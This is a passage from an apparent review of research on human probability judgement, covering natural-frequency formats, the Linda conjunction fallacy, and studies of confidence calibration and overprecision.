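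Brase and Hill reply that a specialised mechanism can still depend on general resources. They point out that a spreadsheet is specialised for numbers but stops working when the computer's battery runs out, and that a physics textbook may baffle good readers without casting doubt on whether humans have an evolved ability for language. The reply is reasonable, since people have to read a problem before any mechanism can work on it, but it means that differences between people are weak evidence on whether the mechanism exists.

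Studies of numeracy, or skill with numbers, have the same limitation. Chapman and Liu found that counts helped only people with high numeracy. Hill and Brase could not reproduce this, and found that counts helped people at all levels. Johnson and Tubau then found that the effect depends on the text. When the problem was long, less numerate people failed in either format. Both sides can accept that counts are little use to someone who can't follow the problem.

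### What people can learn

If counts suit the mind best, lessons that use them should last longest. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught some students to put probabilities into Bayes's theorem and others to build diagrams of natural frequencies. Both groups started near zero. After the lessons, the first group got about 60% of answers right and the second got 75% to 90%. Five weeks later, the first group had fallen to about 20%, while the second had kept most of its gain. In a similar study of medical students by Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage, 47% of those taught with natural frequencies found the right answer two months later, compared with 16% of those taught the formula.

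Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer partly attributed their result to evolution. But a short method is also easier to remember than a long one, so the comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Motivation also mattered. Students who had learned the formula kept their success rate at about 70% when they expected a reward for doing well later, and some said they had practised in the meantime.

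A training study by Sirota and colleagues, which Fenwick and colleagues describe, made a closer comparison. Students used pictures and learned from examples worded either as chances or as frequencies. They got 64% to 74% of answers right immediately afterwards and about 55% a week later. The results were five times as probable if the two wordings worked equally well as if one worked better. Students seem to have learned how the sets fit together, which they could do with either wording. This favours the nested sets account over a mechanism that needs frequencies, although the chances again used the same convenient whole numbers.

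### Competence as a set of tools

Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson suggest starting instead with the people who get these problems right. Some solve them in percentages without help, and others learn to. In a Korean study, medical students scored about 86% whether they learned a formula or a diagram of natural frequencies, and those who already knew formulas often did as well or better with the formula. Fenwick and colleagues therefore propose that competence is a set of tools, most of them learned. These include Bayes's theorem, diagrams drawn or imagined, ways of identifying the groups in a question, knowledge of what might cause a false positive, and the ability to turn a text into a mathematical problem.

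They borrow from research on expertise. Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, but with training, students have learned to repeat more than 80, partly by treating groups of digits as running times. They had learned a way of organising digits, without improving their memory in general. A statistician may similarly have ways of organising percentages that a beginner lacks.

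There is some evidence that people use different methods. Woike and colleagues analysed more than 10,000 answers to problems stated in probabilities and could match about 64% of them to one of six rules, of which only Bayes's theorem is correct in general. But a matching answer does not prove that someone used the rule, because a person who imagines 1,000 patients and counts them gets the same number as one who uses the theorem.

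Fenwick and colleagues call their proposal programmatic, and they have not yet specified how people choose among the tools they have. This makes the proposal hard to refute, because it can explain any success by a suitable tool and any failure by a missing or badly chosen one. Gigerenzer made much the same complaint about Kahneman and Tversky's heuristics. To make the idea more precise, Fenwick and colleagues suggest asking experts and beginners to think aloud as they work, and recording where they look.

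The proposal also leaves the evolutionary question open, because the tools may include an inborn method for dealing with counts. Adults who can read a word problem have had years of schooling, so testing completely untrained minds would require studying newborns. Gigerenzer and colleagues came somewhat closer by testing schoolchildren with natural frequencies and arrays of icons. Most of the fourth-graders found the exact answer. People can therefore use counts with relatively little mathematical training, but the icons also showed the children which group was inside which.

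## The Linda problem in probabilities and in frequencies

Counts usually shorten the arithmetic in a Bayesian problem, so it is hard to tell whether they also help in some other way. The conjunction error is a better test of this because people can avoid it without calculating anything, as long as they see that two things together cannot be more probable than one of them alone. Suppose a group of 100 women includes 5 bank tellers. At most 5 women in the group can be feminist bank tellers, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The probability that a woman picked at random from the group is a feminist bank teller is therefore at most 5%.

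Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow the rule that two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. They described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Students ranked eight statements about her by probability. One was that she is a bank teller, and a longer one was that she is both a bank teller and an active feminist. Of 88 students with no training in statistics, 89% ranked the longer statement as more probable. So did 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses on probability and statistics.

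Another group ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical person each one described. Their average ranks had a correlation of 0.98 with the average probability ranks, as one would expect if people judged probability by representativeness. When the researchers left out the description and said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the conjunction rule.

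### Attempts to make the rule obvious

Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to notice that one statement included the other, and tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to help them. When they showed 142 students only the two statements, 85% still chose the longer one. When they changed the shorter statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, 57% of 75 students still rated the longer one as more likely. They also gave 58 students an argument for each answer. The argument for the shorter statement was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the argument for the longer one was that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. The second argument convinced 65% of the students.

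Training did help when the comparison was this plain. Only 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error when they rated the two statements.

Doctors made the same error when judging symptoms. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 specialists in internal medicine to rank patients' possible symptoms by probability. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath but very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked a typical and an untypical symptom together as more probable than the untypical one alone. The instructions said that a patient could have several of the symptoms, and 60 of the 62 doctors later asked about this had understood it. When the researchers showed another 24 doctors their own errors, most were surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

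### Asking for counts

The error can also occur in problems that don't involve resemblance to a type of person. In one, students estimated what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher figure for the men who met both conditions. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to the link between age and heart attacks, which makes the two seem to belong together. When they told students that the survey covered 100 men and asked how many were in each group, only 25% of 117 students made the error. They suggested that mentioning individual cases helps people see that one group is part of the other.

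Fiedler (1988), in *The dependence of the conjunction fallacy on subtle linguistic factors*, found a similar improvement with Linda and six other problems. After describing a person, he asked either for probabilities or for frequencies among 100 people like that person. On average, 73% of answers broke the conjunction rule in the probability version and 23% in the frequency version. In a second experiment with five problems, the figures were 70% and 25%. The improvement was just as large when the group had 168 people, so it did not depend on a round number.

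Other researchers have found smaller effects. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, mention a study by Jones, Jones and Frisch in which the error rate was 85% for single cases and 81% for frequencies. It isn't clear whether Jones and colleagues asked for counts or percentages, which could matter a good deal, judging by the health survey.

### What "probable" and "and" can mean

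Hertwig and Gigerenzer argue that many people who seem to break the rule have understood the question differently. Someone who takes "probable" to mean "plausible", for example, can reasonably choose the longer statement, because it makes a more plausible story about Linda. Hertwig and Gigerenzer explain such readings with the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners assume whatever a speaker tells them is relevant. If "probable" has its mathematical meaning, the description of Linda doesn't help people compare the two statements, because the rule gives the answer whatever she is like. People therefore look for a meaning that makes the description relevant.

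To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom made the error. They then asked the students to explain "probability" to someone who did not know the word. Of the 39 explanations, 7 were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who had made the error gave no mathematical explanation. Another 20 students answered a version of the problem that asked for counts. None of them made the error, and 54 of their 55 explanations of "frequency" were mathematical.

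In another experiment, students rated how typical Linda was of bank tellers, feminists and feminist bank tellers before judging probabilities. This gave the description a purpose of its own. The error rate fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who thought aloud. The result supports the argument from relevance, but it also fits Kahneman and Tversky's account, because people who have just rated resemblance may be less likely to give the same answer when asked about probability.

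Hertwig and Gigerenzer also tried to find out why asking about counts reduces the error. When they asked how many of 200 women like Linda belonged to each group, 13% of students made the error. When they left out the number 200, 16% did, so stating the size of the group made little difference. When they told students that Linda had been picked at random from the 200 women and asked for the probability that she was a bank teller, 67% made the error. They concluded that the word "probability" was mainly responsible. However, the questions about counts also asked about a group of women, while the question about probability asked about one woman, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the word from the effect of thinking about a group.

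An unclear "probable" cannot explain the drop in errors in the health survey. The phrase "What percentage of the men surveyed" has a mathematical meaning, refers to a group, and does not contain the word "probable". Yet 65% of students made the error, and changing percentages to counts removed most of it.

People may also misread "a bank teller" as meaning a bank teller who is not a feminist, because it appears next to "a bank teller and active in the feminist movement". Dulany and Hilton, whose work Hertwig and Gigerenzer review, asked 61 people how they had understood the shorter statement. Of the 32 who had made the error, only 16 had read it as leaving open whether Linda was a feminist. By this measure, 26% of the 61 made a true error. But they explained their reading after they had answered, and some may have picked the one that made their answer look sensible.

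Adding a third statement, that Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist, can block this reading. When Morier and Borgida added it, the error rate was 77%, compared with 80% without it. In a similar problem about Bill, an unimaginative man who might be an accountant or play jazz, the same change cut the rate from 77% to 49%. Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, conclude that researchers have controlled for misreadings of "probable", "and" and the shorter statement in many ways without making the effect disappear. In an earlier study by Tentori, Bonini and Osherson, which used problems like Linda's in both probabilities and frequencies, most people took "and" to mean that both things were true, and many of them still made the error.

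### An adversarial collaboration

In most of these frequency experiments, people saw both groups and could compare them. Kahneman and Tversky therefore asked Stanford students about 1,000 women like Linda, with and without that comparison. Among students who estimated both the number of bank tellers and the number of "bank tellers and active feminists", 64% obeyed the conjunction rule. When each student estimated only one of these numbers, the typical answer was between 13 and 20 for bank tellers and more than 50 for bank tellers and active feminists.

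The psychologist Ralph Hertwig suspected that some students had taken "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean everyone in either group, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". When he repeated the experiment in Munich, students estimated an average of 132 bank tellers and 337 "bank tellers and active feminists". Students who instead read "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement" gave an average estimate of 125. Nearly a third of those who read the "and" version asked the experimenter which meaning was intended.

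Hertwig and Kahneman then designed experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and the three reported the results in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). Both expected "who are" to remove the effect, though Kahneman thought it would do so by prompting people to think about which women were in both groups. Hertwig predicted that "bank tellers and are active feminists", which is hard to read as "either", would also remove the effect. Kahneman predicted that the effect would remain, because people would still picture a typical feminist bank teller and compare her with Linda. He predicted the same for "feminist bank tellers", which has no "and".

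Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda belonged to one of the groups. In the first experiment, they also estimated the number of high school teachers. Hertwig designed the next experiment, which dropped this extra question. Kahneman designed the last one, in which people ranked and then estimated five other groups as well. The average estimates were:

| | With one other group | Alone | With five other groups |
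|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

When people judged a group alongside one other, the effect occurred with all three phrases, so Hertwig and Kahneman were both wrong about "who are". It also occurred with "feminist bank tellers", at 32.3. When people judged a group alone, the effect occurred only with "and", as Hertwig had predicted. When they judged it alongside five others, the effect returned for "and are", as Kahneman had predicted. A second description, of a rebellious man called James who might be an artist or a Republican, produced no effect in the first experiment but the same pattern as Linda's in the other two.

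The other groups mattered more than anyone had expected. Hertwig pointed out that adding five of these groups lowered the estimate for bank tellers from 21.4 to 14.3 and left the one for "and are" almost unchanged. An experimenter could therefore create or remove the effect by choosing what else people had to judge. He also distrusts comparisons between separate sets of people, because they may have different standards in mind. This is a serious worry when people rate something on a vague scale, but less so when they estimate a number out of 100.

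Kahneman thought that comparing groups led people to judge by resemblance, while considering one group alone gave them time to notice what "and are" implies. He admitted that he formed this explanation after seeing the results, but proposed testing it by checking whether the effect returns when distracted people judge one group alone. He also denied that anyone had read "and" as "either", since "and" and "and are" gave the same results in two of the experiments. But the two wordings gave different results in the other experiment, where the misreading remains a reasonable explanation. By the end, Hertwig accepted that unclear wording was only one cause of the effect in frequencies, and Kahneman accepted that some conditions override judgement by resemblance.

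Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the work in 2021 in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the effect for Linda and no support for the idea that unclear wording explains it, but they found no effect for James. FORRT's entry in an online atlas of replications, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, classes the outcome as mixed.

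### Do the rules apply to a single event?

Gigerenzer makes the frequentist objection that the rules of probability do not bind judgements about single events, which would apply to Linda even if everyone understood the wording. *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 1996) argues that Kahneman and Tversky are free to hold a different philosophy but should not use it to declare other people's judgements wrong. It also calls their standard "content-blind", because the same answer counts as correct whether or not anyone reads the description of Linda.

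Kahneman and Tversky replied that the conjunction rule needs no numerical probabilities. It concerns only which of two things is more likely, and it rests on logic, since Linda cannot be a feminist bank teller without being a bank teller. They added that most people would agree that a given person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and would call the opposite judgement a mistake. Gigerenzer answered that this judgement could be sensible if the person were close to death, because listeners would take the question to be about this week or the rest of the year. He also found it odd to defend a rule by appealing to the intuitions of people who supposedly break it. His example shows that people can reinterpret a question, but under his reinterpretation the two periods no longer overlap, so the rule does not apply.

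Kahneman and Tversky's best argument is about bets. Suppose you would pay 30p for a ticket worth £1 if Linda is a feminist bank teller, and would accept 20p for a ticket worth £1 if she is a bank teller. If you make both trades, you lose £1.10 if she is a bank teller but not a feminist, and 10p otherwise. As with the two tickets on tomorrow's rain, you lose money in every case, and this doesn't depend on what you think "probability" means.

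This argument applies only to people who would act on their answers, and someone who meant "plausible" might bet differently. Tversky and Kahneman had tested this by asking 60 students which statement about Linda they would bet on to win $10. Of these, 56% chose the longer statement, compared with 85% when the question was about probability. The drop suggests that some people had meant something else by "probable". A majority still chose the worse bet, though a few may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist.

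A game with a die avoids that possibility. The experimenter rolled a die with four green faces and two red ones 20 times, and players won $25 if the sequence they had chosen turned up on successive rolls. They could choose red-green-red-red-red, or the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can win only when the shorter one also wins. Yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose the longer sequence, which looks more typical of a mostly green die. When the researchers gave other students an argument for each choice, 76% accepted the correct argument.

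Hertwig and Gigerenzer cite a suggestion that players might have been betting on the numbers of reds and greens, in any order. The longer option would then be the better bet, because the probability of four reds and two greens in six rolls is 8.2%, compared with 4.1% for four reds and one green in five rolls. But the instructions asked for a sequence. Gigerenzer himself replied that Fiedler had found few errors in the die problem when he asked for frequencies. That is useful evidence about how to prevent the error, but it doesn't answer Kahneman and Tversky's question of whether he would call it a mistake to choose a bet that can only do worse.

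### How much of the error survives in counts

Most of the error disappears when people see both groups and estimate how many belong to each. Hertwig and Gigerenzer put the median error rate in the Linda problem at 87% when people rank probabilities and 17% when they estimate counts. People who estimate probabilities also make fewer errors than people who rank them, so about 30 points of this difference probably come from estimating instead of ranking.

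Asking for frequencies reduces the conjunction error much less when each person sees only one of the groups. Tversky and Kahneman asked how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "-ing", and how many would have "n" as their sixth letter. All the "-ing" words also have "n" in sixth place, but they are easier to think of. The median estimates were 13.4 for "-ing" and 4.7 for "n". Hertwig and Gigerenzer repeated this with separate sets of students, whose average estimates were 425 and 212 words out of 2,000. When 31 other students answered both questions together, the averages were 282 and 457, and 26% of the students gave the higher estimate for "-ing".

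Gigerenzer denies that answers from separate groups can show an inconsistency, since no individual has contradicted herself. Kahneman and Tversky compare this to denying that a trial can show one drug to be better than another because no patient took both. They also think separate questions are closer to ordinary life, in which a doctor or political analyst usually considers one possibility without anyone pointing out a broader one.

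These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people go wrong only because they are given percentages or questions about single events. In the questions about words, people estimated counts of something they read all the time, and still gave the smaller group the larger number. A defender of an evolved mechanism for counts could reply that nobody tallies words by their sixth letter and the women like Linda are imaginary, so the mechanism had no counts to use. This is a fair reply, but it means that asking for counts is not enough to activate the mechanism.

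The nested sets account does better. In the health survey, Tversky and Kahneman asked some students to estimate the percentage of men over 55 before estimating the percentage who were over 55 and had had a heart attack. This cut the error rate from 65% to 31% without using counts. Using counts alone did only slightly better, at 25%, and the two changes together cut the rate to 11%. Neither change reduced the arithmetic, so both probably helped by drawing attention to the groups. But this explains only how people come to notice the error. Explaining why they favour the smaller group in the first place still requires resemblance, ease of recall or a link between cause and effect, or perhaps, as other researchers have proposed, random noise in people's estimates.

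## Confidence and accuracy

A person who never makes a conjunction error can still be far too sure that she is right. Psychologists usually measure this by asking general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as which of two cities has more people. Participants choose an answer and rate their confidence in it from 50% (a pure guess) to 100% (certainty). This tests calibration, and the experimenter needs only a list of the right answers to score it.

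### The calibration curve

Suppose a woman answers 40 such questions, with these results:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 70% | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| 100% | 10 | 8 | 80% |

To draw her calibration curve, one plots the share correct against the stated confidence. If she were perfectly calibrated, the four points would lie on a diagonal line. Hers starts on the diagonal, then lies 10 points below it at 70% confidence and 20 points below it at both 90% and 100%. Her overconfidence is

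mean confidence − proportion correct = 77.5% − 65% = 12.5 percentage points

An overconfidence score can hide errors that cancel out. If someone is 50% confident in half of their answers and gets 65% of those right, and is 100% confident in the other half and gets 85% right, their average confidence and accuracy are both 75%. Their overconfidence is therefore zero, but they are still poorly calibrated because they are underconfident on the first half and overconfident on the second.

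The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff obtained some of the classic results in 1977. According to Plous's *Overconfidence*, they showed people children's drawings and asked whether each came from Europe or Asia. People were right 53% of the time, with an average confidence of 68%. When people predicted whether shares would rise or fall, they were right 47% of the time and 65% confident.

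*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) reports that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found people overconfident when they got fewer than about 75% of the questions right, and underconfident when the questions were easier and they got more right. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect.

### Confidence as the success rate of a cue

One early explanation was that people choose an answer and then search their memories for supporting evidence. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) proposed instead that people judge well, and that their confidence in an answer reflects how often the same kind of clue has been right before.

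Suppose someone asks a West German student in 1990 whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants. She first tries to remember the two populations. If she can, she answers and says she is 100% confident. If she can't, she thinks of both as members of a larger class, German cities, and looks for a cue, a fact that tends to go with size. A good cue is whether a city has a football team in the top division. Gigerenzer and his colleagues checked every pair of West German cities with over 100,000 people in which only one city had such a team, and that city was larger in 91% of the pairs. If this cue applied, she would pick the city with the team and say she is 91% confident.

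Neither Heidelberg nor Bonn had a team, so she tries other cues, such as whether a city is a state capital or has a short code on its licence plates. She stops at the first cue that separates the two cities and uses that cue's past success rate as her confidence. If no cue separates them, she guesses and gives her confidence as 50%.

The theory assumes that people notice without trying how often things go together, and so learn roughly the right success rate for each cue. They should then be well calibrated on randomly chosen pairs of cities. But quiz writers like surprising questions, such as whether Rome or New York is farther north. The answer is Rome, and almost everyone gets it wrong. In 100 random pairs of cities to which the football cue applies, the cue fails in nine. If a quiz contains those nine pairs and only nine of the others, our student will be right half the time but 91% confident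 on every question. She is using the cue as well as before, so her overconfidence comes from the choice of questions.

The theory also predicts how accurately people will estimate how many of their last 50 answers were right. They judge this from their experience of quizzes, which they know to be tricky. Their estimates should therefore be about right for an ordinary quiz and too low for questions about randomly chosen cities.

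### Random questions

Gigerenzer and colleagues tested both predictions on 80 students at the University of Konstanz. They drew 25 of the 65 large West German cities at random and asked about all 300 pairs. They also asked 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first.

| | Ordinary quiz questions | Random pairs of cities |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 66.7% | 70.8% |
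| Correct answers | 52.9% | 71.7% |
| Overconfidence | 13.8 points | −0.9 points |
| Error in estimated number correct out of 50 | about 1 too low | about 9 too low |

Overconfidence disappeared when the questions were chosen at random, as the theory predicts. When the students said they were certain, they were right 72% of the time on the quiz questions and 91% of the time on the randomly chosen questions about cities. Warning half of the students that people tend to overestimate their knowledge made no difference. Offering a prize for the best performance made overconfidence slightly worse.

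The students judged their number of correct answers accurately only on the quiz. On the city questions, they typically thought they had got about 27 out of 50 right, when they had got about 36. Asking for a count made them think of a different class of events, and they were accurate when the questions were typical of that class. It therefore did not make people more accurate in general. Gigerenzer and his colleagues say their theory does not predict that frequency judgements will be better calibrated than confidence.

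In a second experiment with 97 students, overconfidence was 15.4 points on the quiz and 2.8 on a new random set of cities. This time the researchers told the students that X% of the answers they gave with X% confidence should be correct. Afterwards they asked the students to estimate the share of correct answers in each confidence category, and 67 estimated less than 100% for the answers they had called certain. Most explained that they had been sure of each answer, but knew that a few would turn out wrong and could not tell which.

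Gigerenzer distinguishes confidence in one answer from the frequency of right answers, and argues that a gap between them violates no rule of probability. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, reply that experimenters tell participants to make the two match, and sometimes pay them for doing so. They add that a client whose lawyer is 99% sure of winning has a right to be annoyed if such cases succeed only 75% of the time. The students' own explanation also counts against Gigerenzer, because someone who expects seven of her 100 "certain" answers to be wrong, and can't tell which seven, has no grounds for being more than 93% confident in any of them.

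### Selection or difficulty

The random questions were also much easier than the quiz questions, so the hard-easy effect could have produced the same result. Gigerenzer and colleagues selected 50 pairs of cities that were as hard as the quiz questions and found the same overconfidence. So the topic of the questions did not cause the result, but their difficulty still could have.

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky made this objection in 1992 and tested it with random pairs of American states. As Brenner and colleagues report, people who judged which state had the larger population were 75% confident and 68% correct. They were more overconfident on two harder topics, voting rates and education levels, where only about half their answers were right.

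Griffin and Tversky explained this by distinguishing the strength of evidence from its weight, and proposed that people focus on strength and give too little attention to weight. Tversky (1992), in *Decision Under Conflict*, gives the example of a letter of recommendation, whose strength is how warm it is and whose weight is how far one can trust the writer. The same distinction applies to a bent coin that lands on one side 60% of the time, when you don't know which side. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Three heads in three spins therefore give odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%. Ten heads in 17 spins give the same odds, because there are again three more heads than tails. But three out of three looks more impressive than ten out of 17, so the theory predicts that people will be overconfident in the first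 case and underconfident in the second. Tversky reports that they were, in experiments that varied the proportion and the size of a sample.

This explanation is close to the neglect of sample size that Tversky and Kahneman had found with decks of cards. It places the error in the mind, so choosing questions at random should not remove it. Brenner and colleagues cite a summary of about 25 data sets, all from randomly drawn questions. On average, people were well calibrated. But in all five sets where they got no more than 65% right, they were overconfident, by an average of 7 percentage points. In all four sets where they got more than 78% right, they were underconfident, by an average of 5 points.

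There is also evidence that question selection matters apart from difficulty. In a study by Ronis and Yates that Gigerenzer and colleagues discuss, people predicted the results of basketball games and answered general-knowledge questions. The games were harder to get right, but people were more overconfident about the general-knowledge questions. Nobody could have chosen the games for their surprising results, because they had not been played yet.

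Juslin and colleagues then compared 95 sets of data from ordinary questions with 35 from randomly selected ones. Average confidence was 73% in both, but people got 64% of the ordinary questions right and 72% of the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points for the ordinary questions and 1 point for the random ones. To address Griffin and Tversky's objection, they matched sets of equal difficulty in which people got fewer than 70% right. People got 65% right in both, but overconfidence averaged 10 points for the ordinary questions and 5 for the random ones. Selection therefore accounts for about half the overconfidence on hard questions.

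### Random error that looks like bias

Part of the remaining overconfidence may come from the way people use the response scale. Older experiments, which plotted people's confidence against the objective probability, had generally found underconfidence, while calibration studies had found overconfidence. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) showed that random error in people's reports could produce both patterns.

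Suppose a man answers 400 questions, with a real chance of being right of 60% on half of them and 90% on the other half. He can tell the two kinds apart, but on 50 questions of each kind he reports the other figure by mistake. He then says "90%" 200 times and is right 165 times, or 82.5%, so he looks overconfident. But on the 200 questions where his real chance was 90%, his average stated confidence was also 82.5%, so he looks underconfident. He has no bias in either direction. The results differ because the first calculation groups his answers by stated confidence and the second groups them by his real chance of being right.

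Brenner and colleagues answer that none of this affects the simplest measure. The man's average confidence is 75% and he is right 75% of the time, so his overconfidence is zero however one draws the graph. In a review, Harvey (1997) similarly complains that those who call overconfidence an artefact of random error are using the word for a different phenomenon.

However, random error can also distort the average when people answer near either end of the scale. Someone who is guessing on every question ought to say "50%". The scale goes no lower, so any slip raises her confidence and makes her look overconfident. On very easy questions, slips can only lower her confidence. Juslin and colleagues estimated how large people's slips are and calculated that these alone would produce overconfidence of 6 points when half the answers are right, and underconfidence of 6 points when all are right.

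Luck can add to the hard-easy effect in another way. A set of questions may happen to include several that a person gets wrong. This lowers her score and raises her measured overconfidence by the same amount, because overconfidence is her confidence minus her score. Low scores and overconfidence therefore tend to go together even if people's judgement is equally good on all questions. Researchers can prevent this by using half the questions to measure difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence.

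Juslin and his colleagues made both corrections to 17 sets of random questions from their own laboratory. Before the corrections, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in people's scores. Afterwards it fell by only 2 points, with a margin of error of 2.7 either way, so the remaining hard-easy effect could be anywhere from zero to moderate. The researchers also warn that errors can build up when one correction is applied on top of another. *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (Merkle, 2009) shows mathematically that almost any kind of judge will display the effect. If so, we can learn little from it about how people think, and Griffin and Tversky's theory loses one of its main supports.

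In *Overconfidence*, Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999) also tried to separate real bias from statistical effects, using three new experiments. They found little general overconfidence on two-choice questions. The overconfidence they did find varied by topic but did not depend on how hard the questions were. Both theories have trouble explaining this. If people had learned the right success rate for every cue, they should have been well calibrated on every topic. If they neglected the weight of evidence, their calibration should have been worst on the hardest questions. Perhaps people know the cues well for some topics and have learned misleading ones for others.

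### Predicting other people

City sizes are a favourable subject for the cue theory, because German students had years of experience with German cities. Brenner and colleagues chose a less familiar task. They had 206 Stanford students rate their own personalities, answer 50 questions about their habits (such as whether they enjoyed gambling) and choose between 28 pairs of occupations. Another 39 students then saw only a short profile, such as "extrovert, intuitive, decisive". Half predicted how one randomly chosen person with that profile had answered, and gave their confidence. The others estimated what percentage of all the people with that profile had given a particular answer.

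The two groups gave almost the same figures. Their average judgement was 72.1%, while the predictions were right 59.6% of the time, an overconfidence of 12.5 percentage points. Asking about a whole group, which greatly reduces the conjunction error, did not reduce overconfidence.

The predictions closely followed what other students thought was typical of each profile, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.89 for the two profiles tested. Another group, who knew nothing about anyone's personality, estimated how common each answer was among students. Their estimates matched the real answers better than the predictions did. The people who saw the profiles would therefore have done better to ignore them, which is another case of base-rate neglect.

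A defender of the cue theory can say that nobody has had the chance to learn how often decisive introverts enjoy gambling, so the students had no success rate to draw on. The researchers had also chosen the questions themselves, to cover a wide range of activities. Both points are fair, because the theory predicts good calibration only in familiar surroundings. But people often have to predict what near-strangers will do, and the students failed to use relevant knowledge they did have about how common each answer was.

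The result also held outside Stanford. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Tel Aviv, with prizes for the most accurate participants, people were 76.9% confident and 56.7% correct. In their review of general-knowledge studies, Juslin and colleagues found no reliable difference between Swedish participants and those from other countries, most of whom were American. The gap between ordinary and random questions appeared in both groups. Juslin and colleagues do accept other researchers' evidence that Asians and Americans judge probability differently, but it was unclear whether this comes from a different way of using the scale or from something deeper.

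### Ranges that are too narrow

The evidence is different when people give a range instead of choosing between two answers. Suppose you estimate the populations of many countries, giving a range for each that you are 90% sure contains the true figure. Nine in ten of your ranges should contain it. *Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) reports that such ranges typically contain the truth less than half the time. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1974 that even when people were supposed to be 98% sure, the truth fell outside their ranges in about 30% of cases.

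Moore and Healy call this overprecision, and distinguish it from overestimating how well you did and overrating yourself compared with other people, which are also called overconfidence. Someone can guess her quiz score correctly on average and rank herself accurately among her classmates, but still be much too certain of each guess. In Moore and Healy's data, people who were too certain in one round were very likely to be too certain in the others, while overestimation of one's own score was far less consistent across rounds.

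Klayman and colleagues found pronounced overconfidence when people gave ranges for their answers, but little when they chose between two options. A general wish to seem knowledgeable does not easily explain this difference, since it should affect both kinds of question. The selection of questions does not easily explain it either. A quiz-setter can choose pairs of cities for which the usual cue suggests the wrong answer, but overconfidence in ranges persisted even when questions were selected at random.

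Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007), in *The naïve intuitive statistician*, proposed that people describe what they remember accurately, but treat a small sample as though it were the whole population. Suppose you correctly remember the populations of five countries that seem similar to Thailand, and you feel sure that Thailand's population lies between the smallest and the largest of them. Thailand is a sixth country of the same kind, so before you know its population, it is as likely as any of the other five to be the smallest of the six or the largest. The chance that it is one or the other is 2 in 6, so your range will contain the true figure only 67% of the time.

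Narrower ranges do worse. The middle three of the five countries you remembered seem to give you a 60% range. But when ranked by size against those five, Thailand could fall in any of six positions, and only two of them are between the second and fourth countries, so this range will be right 33% of the time. If you remembered 100 countries, the range given by the middle 60 would be right 58% of the time, and the problem would nearly disappear.

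The same small sample causes much less overconfidence if someone else sets the range. Suppose she asks how likely it is that Thailand has between 20 and 80 million people. Three of your five countries do, so you answer "60%". Someone else might think of five countries and find that two or four are in the range, but these errors go in both directions and average out. But the ranges you set yourself are consistently too narrow, because you fitted them to the cases you happened to remember. The theory therefore predicts more overconfidence for ranges than for other questions that ask for the same information. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) starts from that contrast between fairly realistic probability judgements and extreme overconfidence in ranges.

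Tversky and Kahneman had instead blamed anchoring, saying that people set both limits too close to their best guess. Juslin and colleagues found some support for this in an earlier study, but they thought the effect was modest and attributed most of the difference between range questions and other questions to random error.

If the sampling explanation is right, percentages and modern quizzes do not cause overprecision. A forager who had visited five valleys and expected the sixth to fall within the same limits would have made the same mistake, even though she was in natural conditions and had counted everything she saw. She could have done better only by seeing more valleys or by learning from surprises to allow a wider margin.

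### People who find out quickly whether they were right

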